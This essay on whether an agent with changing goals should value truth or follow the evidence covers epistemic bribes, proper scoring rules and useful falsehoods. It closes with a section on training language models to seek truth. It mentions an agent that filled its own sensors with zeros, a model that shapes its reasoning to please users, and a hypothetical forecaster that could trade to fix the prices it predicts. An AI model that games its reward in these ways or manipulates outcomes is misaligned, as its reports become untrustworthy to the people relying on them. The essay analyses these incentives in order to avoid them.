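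When an agent's goals change without warning, valuing truth for its own sake helps only if that value survives the change. If the grower had loved truth as well as apples, she could have lost interest in apples and stayed curious. But if a blow to the head had taken away her curiosity instead, her only reasons to seek the truth would have come from her other goals. A developer who retrains a system may change several of its goals at once, and nothing guarantees that a love of truth would survive.

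If an agent foresees the change, a mild love of truth may not be enough to alter its decisions. Judged by tonight's goal, the carter who will want to lose his cart tomorrow expects a value of 6 if he doesn't ask about the bridge and 4.2 if he does. He will ask only if he values his later self knowing the answer at more than 1.8. Misleading his later self was worth 8.8, so he would prefer to tell that self the truth only if he valued the difference between a true and a false belief at more than 4.6.

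People may also be wrong about whether they value truth for its own sake. The forum post *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who suspects that we mainly care about *thinking* we like truth, since natural selection favoured looking truthful more than wanting the truth about remote matters. One reader replied that people really do enjoy chocolate, even though that enjoyment evolved because it led them to eat calories.Humans could similarly have evolved to look truthful by caring about truth, the reader argued, which would also save them from having to keep their lies straight. Another reader objected that natural selection produces false signals whenever they are easier to produce than true ones, as with harmless frogs that look poisonous. Both replies seem right, so the origin of the desire for truth doesn't settle whether a given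 person has it.

### Accuracy as a habit

A habit doesn't depend on what the agent wants at the moment, so it can outlast the goal that produced it. If the grower takes up a third goal next year, perhaps keeping tender plants on the terrace, she will already have a complete record of the frosts. An agent that checked only what its current goal required would have gaps in its records.

But her habit covers only temperatures. A more general rule would be to look hardest for evidence against whatever she would like to be true. Darwin followed a rule of this kind when he wrote down unwelcome facts at once. Such a rule suits an agent with changing goals because it applies to whatever the agent wants at the time. Under this rule, she would have looked for signs of frost when she wanted apples, and she would look for signs that the seed has failed now that she wants a meadow.

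A person who can examine her habits can also drop them. Suppose the grower asks why she still goes out to check the thermometer. The philosopher Larry Laudan, as Bondy quotes him, holds that all good reasons are instrumental, so on his view she should keep the habit only if it still serves some goal of hers. Willoughby would point out that following the evidence serves many of her goals. That is a good reason to keep following the evidence in general, but a poor reason to go out and check the thermometer in the rain.

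The habit is more vulnerable when the agent foresees that its goals will change. If the carter always asks about bridges, he will ask tonight and lose 1.8 by his present goal. If he notices this beforehand, he has a reason to make an exception. So the habit protects his later self's beliefs only if he doesn't think about it or can't help following it. The more easily an agent can revise itself, the less it can count on either condition.

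### One falsehood in return for many truths

Wanting the truth might not lead an agent to follow the evidence. William James noticed that someone who wanted only to have true beliefs could succeed by believing everything, while someone who wanted only to avoid false ones could succeed by believing nothing. Philosophers therefore usually combine the two aims, but an agent with the combined goal might still believe something against the evidence if doing so made its other beliefs more accurate.

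*Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) discusses a case that originated with Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. He is such a bad liar that he would have to believe in God to get it. With the money, he would learn many important truths and correct many of his mistakes. If only the balance of true and false beliefs mattered, these gains would outweigh one false belief, but almost everyone agrees that he would not be justified in believing in God for this reason.

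Berker thinks the mistake is to add up results across different propositions. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons when it lets one person suffer so that others can benefit. Berker argues that epistemologists who start from the value of true belief ignore the separateness of propositions in the same way. Most people accept some such sacrifices in ethics, but he thinks nobody should accept any when judging whether a belief is justified.

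He is arguing about which beliefs are justified, and the philosophers he criticises don't claim that everyone wants the truth. But if an agent has truth as a final goal, the case shows what that goal gives it reason to do. A scientist with that goal should take the grant if he can bring himself to believe. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* describes this as also being a well-known problem for instrumentalist views of reasons for belief.

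*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* quotes an example from Hilary Greaves that makes the bargain easier to calculate. Emily is walking in a garden and can see a child playing in front of her. Other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. They will all come out if she is certain that there is no child in front of her, but each has only an even chance of coming out if she is certain that there is one.

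Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse, and we score Emily's credences with the quadratic penalty. If she believes there is a child in front of her, her penalty for that belief is 0. Her best credence for each of the other ten is 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25, so her total is 2.5. If she believes there is no child in front of her, her penalty for that belief is 1, but she can be certain and right about the other ten, so her total is 1. The false belief gives the lower total whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

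One reply is to return to Foley's goal of believing truths *now*, which excludes later rewards. Berker objects that deliberation takes time. Someone working out whether the library is open wants the right answer when she finishes, not when she starts. An agent with changing goals also needs a lasting reason to care about truth, which the restriction removes. If the carter wants only to be right tonight, his love of truth gives him no reason to care what he believes tomorrow.

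Foley's restriction to what someone believes now doesn't rule out every case of accepting a false belief to gain true ones either. Berker imagines someone who has three equally plausible statements that can't all be true, and who knows that exactly one is false. If he gives up on the puzzle and believes all three, he has two true beliefs and one false one at the same moment. Counting a falsehood as twice as bad as a truth is good would cancel the advantage, but a paradox with more statements, only one of them false, would restore it.

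This case is less of a problem for someone who values accurate credences rather than many true beliefs. If he gives each of the three statements a credence of 2/3, his total penalty is 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 2/3. If he is certain of all three, it is 1. The same holds for a longer paradox. With a strictly proper score, an agent can't expect to gain by departing from its evidence if its credences don't affect the facts or what else it will come to believe. The cases of the scientist and Emily are still problems, because the scientist's belief in God would get him the grant and Emily's belief would bring the children out.

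An agent could also adopt whichever rule for forming beliefs produces the most truths. Berker's counterexample is the rule of believing that whatever number you consider isn't prime. Of the numbers up to 1,000, 168 are prime, so the rule is right 83% of the time. Up to a million it is right 92% of the time, and the share approaches 100% as the range grows. But the rule doesn't justify anyone in concluding that 7 isn't prime. A defender could say that the rule is too crude, and that anyone who can divide has a better one. Berker answers that we can suppose the person has no better rule, and that a more specific rule would face a similar counterexample.

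Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, asks whether a better theory of aiming at accuracy could avoid these results. In Carr's example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose your evidence supports a credence of 0.5. If you adopt a credence of *x*, the chance will become *x*, and your expected penalty will be

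*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*).

Your expected inaccuracy is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. So if you want to be accurate, you should become certain either that you will succeed or that you will fail, and both are equally good. Greaves accepts this conclusion, but Carr thinks it is wrong because your evidence favours neither.

We can get 0.5 by judging every credence as if adopting it had no effect on the chance. The expected penalty is then 0.5(1 − *x*)² + 0.5*x*², which is smallest at 0.5. Carr points out that this no longer calculates how accurate you can expect to be if you adopt the credence. So in these cases we can't both keep the rule of following the evidence and explain our rules by the aim of being accurate. Carr keeps the rule and says it needs some other justification.

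If Carr is right, a final goal of truth and a rule of following the evidence are different commitments, and only the rule makes an agent turn down bribes. The difference may seldom matter to the grower, because her beliefs don't affect the frost. It matters more to an agent whose confidence influences other people, or one that can choose what it will have to predict. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent took a bribe of this kind when it filled its own sensors with zeros, but their knowledge-seeking agent did not.

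### Whether a falsehood stays in one place

A bargain like the scientist's depends on his being able to hold one false belief without affecting the rest of his thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that he can't, because truths are connected and anyone who protects one falsehood will need others to support it. This argument doesn't apply to Sharadin's mistaken belief about rain in Paris, because he didn't protect it and gave it up as soon as a colleague corrected him. Someone who refuses to give up a belief has to dismiss the evidence against it, and this affects what she thinks of her sources.

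Suppose the grower can't bear to doubt that her well is clean. She has been 95% confident that the laboratory in town is careful. A careful laboratory would wrongly report contamination 1% of the time, and a careless one half the time. The laboratory reports contamination. If she holds fast to the clean well, her confidence that the laboratory is careful has to fall to

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.28.

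If the errors are independent, it falls below 0.01 after a second bad report. The same laboratory tests her soil, so she will now ignore good advice about her meadow, which she never wanted to be wrong about.

Readers of the forum post about Hanson discussed a more extreme case, in which Omega, an imaginary being with enormous power, will destroy everything you value unless you stop believing that red pandas exist. One reader thought you should stop if you could. Another replied that there is no Omega, that nobody can simply stop believing in red pandas, and that what people do to themselves when they defend useful falsehoods is far messier than they think. A third gave herself perhaps a 5% chance of managing it. She would tell herself that the animals in the videos looked mechanical, that a real animal would have a more sensible name, and that her belief amused everybody. Each of these thoughts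 is another falsehood, which is roughly what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

People sometimes face threats like Omega's. A reader mentioned inquisitions and secret police, and added that someone who hides a forbidden belief has to keep track of what he pretends to believe and may let something slip. Sincerely believing the official falsehood could be safer for him.

He can limit the damage by not applying the falsehood everywhere. Another reader imagined someone whose chance of success is always three quarters of her confidence. She does best by being certain of success, which gives her a 75% chance. A stranger then offers her $100 if she succeeds, provided she pays him $10,000 if she fails. Because she is certain of success, she expects to gain $100, but the bet's expected value is 0.75 × $100 − 0.25 × $10,000 = −$2,425. The reader suggested that people protect themselves by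 avoiding anything very unusual, even when it seems logical. So she can keep the useful falsehood if she refuses to act on it when strangers offer her bets. The grower could similarly distrust the laboratory only about water. Both people would limit the falsehood's effects by reasoning inconsistently, and both would need some way to recognise the situations in which it would harm them.

Hanson's argument suggests that some false beliefs need little effort to keep them from doing harm. He starts from research on psychological distance, which finds that people think about remote things in general terms and about nearby things in detail. He adds that we think about remote matters largely to manage how we look to others, so false beliefs about them could do us little harm and some good. Because studies report that religious people lead happier and more moral lives, he recommended religion even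 to people who found its claims unsupported. The forum post rejects this, partly on the argument, which it credits to Yudkowsky, that giving up on truth weakens a person's thinking in general.

Hanson's argument is strongest for an agent whose goals stay the same, because whether a subject is remote depends partly on the agent's goals. The climate fifty years from now is remote to someone selling this year's apples, but not to someone planting oaks. An agent that expects to pursue many goals, or can't foresee its next one, has some reason to avoid convenient falsehoods about remote subjects, since it can't tell which ones it will need to know about. This reason is weak for subjects such as the origin of the universe, which very few goals would make relevant.

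A related dispute is whether we may reject a claim because of the consequences of accepting it. LessWrong's page on the *appeal to consequence* presents this as a dilemma, because yielding to such an appeal may mean accepting a falsehood, while refusing may do practical harm. In a *dialogue on appeals to consequences*, a charity claims to have saved 2,170 puppies for $1.2 million, or $553 each. A critic who has talked to former employees thinks it saved only 138, which would be about $8,700 each. His friend Quinn tells him it is bad to say so, whether or not it is true.

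One reader of the *dialogue on appeals to consequences* objected that the example is misleading because Quinn is wrong about the consequences, and wanted a case in which the consequences really were bad but Quinn was still wrong. A separate passage there describes a real danger, which led the physicist Leo Szilard to try to persuade colleagues not to publish work that could lead to a nuclear chain reaction. He didn't try to stop believing that a chain reaction was possible, and he could see the danger only because he believed it. His case supports keeping quiet about some truths, but not being wrong about them. If Quinn doubted the critic's figures because they were unwelcome, he would go on giving money to a charity that might save very few puppies.

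### Training a system to seek the truth

Developers can try to give an artificial system either kind of commitment. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a paper from an Anthropic research fellowship and not a statement of company policy, defines truth-seeking as a language model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it acquired in training. A model can therefore be honest without seeking the truth, like the chatbot that deferred to the Pope. The definition covers only an ability, so it leaves open whether the model would use it out of habit or because it wanted the truth.

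The proposal then lists seven ways of failing to seek the truth, including hiding confusion behind technical detail, repeating common wisdom, and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong. The researchers found promising measures for six of them. The measure of confirmation bias uses the fact that a rational agent can't predict which way new reasoning will move its credence. If a model's reasoning moves its credence in many claims from 0.7 to an average of 0.8, and in many others from 0.3 to an average of 0.2, that reasoning tends to strengthen whatever the model already believed. The researchers report that models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

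They also found that a model reasoned less well when a user supported a wrong answer that was easy to defend. It became less likely to mention considerations that were harder to think of but made more sense. If a developer has trained the model to please people, the user's opinion could therefore affect which evidence the model considers as well as what it says.

Training against one of these failures mostly didn't reduce the others, though we might expect it to if a model had a single general goal of truth. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. The system instructions that made models better at forecasting did not make them better at reviewing papers. This pattern looks more like a collection of narrow habits, though a model could also want the truth in general and have the skills to find it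 only in some subjects. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

One of their methods comes closer to making accuracy a goal. They rewarded a model for its forecasts using the Brier score, the quadratic penalty for predictions of events. Its forecasts improved, and it became less inclined to shape its answers to what people would find acceptable. Because the score is strictly proper, the model would earn the most reward by following the evidence, provided its forecasts did not affect the events.

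That condition would be harder to meet for a system that both predicts and acts. Suppose a developer rewards a system for accurate forecasts of apple prices and also lets it trade apples. Its expected penalty is 0.25 when a price is as likely to rise as fall, and almost zero when it has fixed the price by its own trading. It would then have the same reason to interfere with the market as the yoga student has to become certain of her handstand. To avoid this, the developer could reward the system only for forecasts of things it can't influence, or train it to follow the evidence as a rule. The rule would also have to survive the next round of training, which might reward the system for something else.
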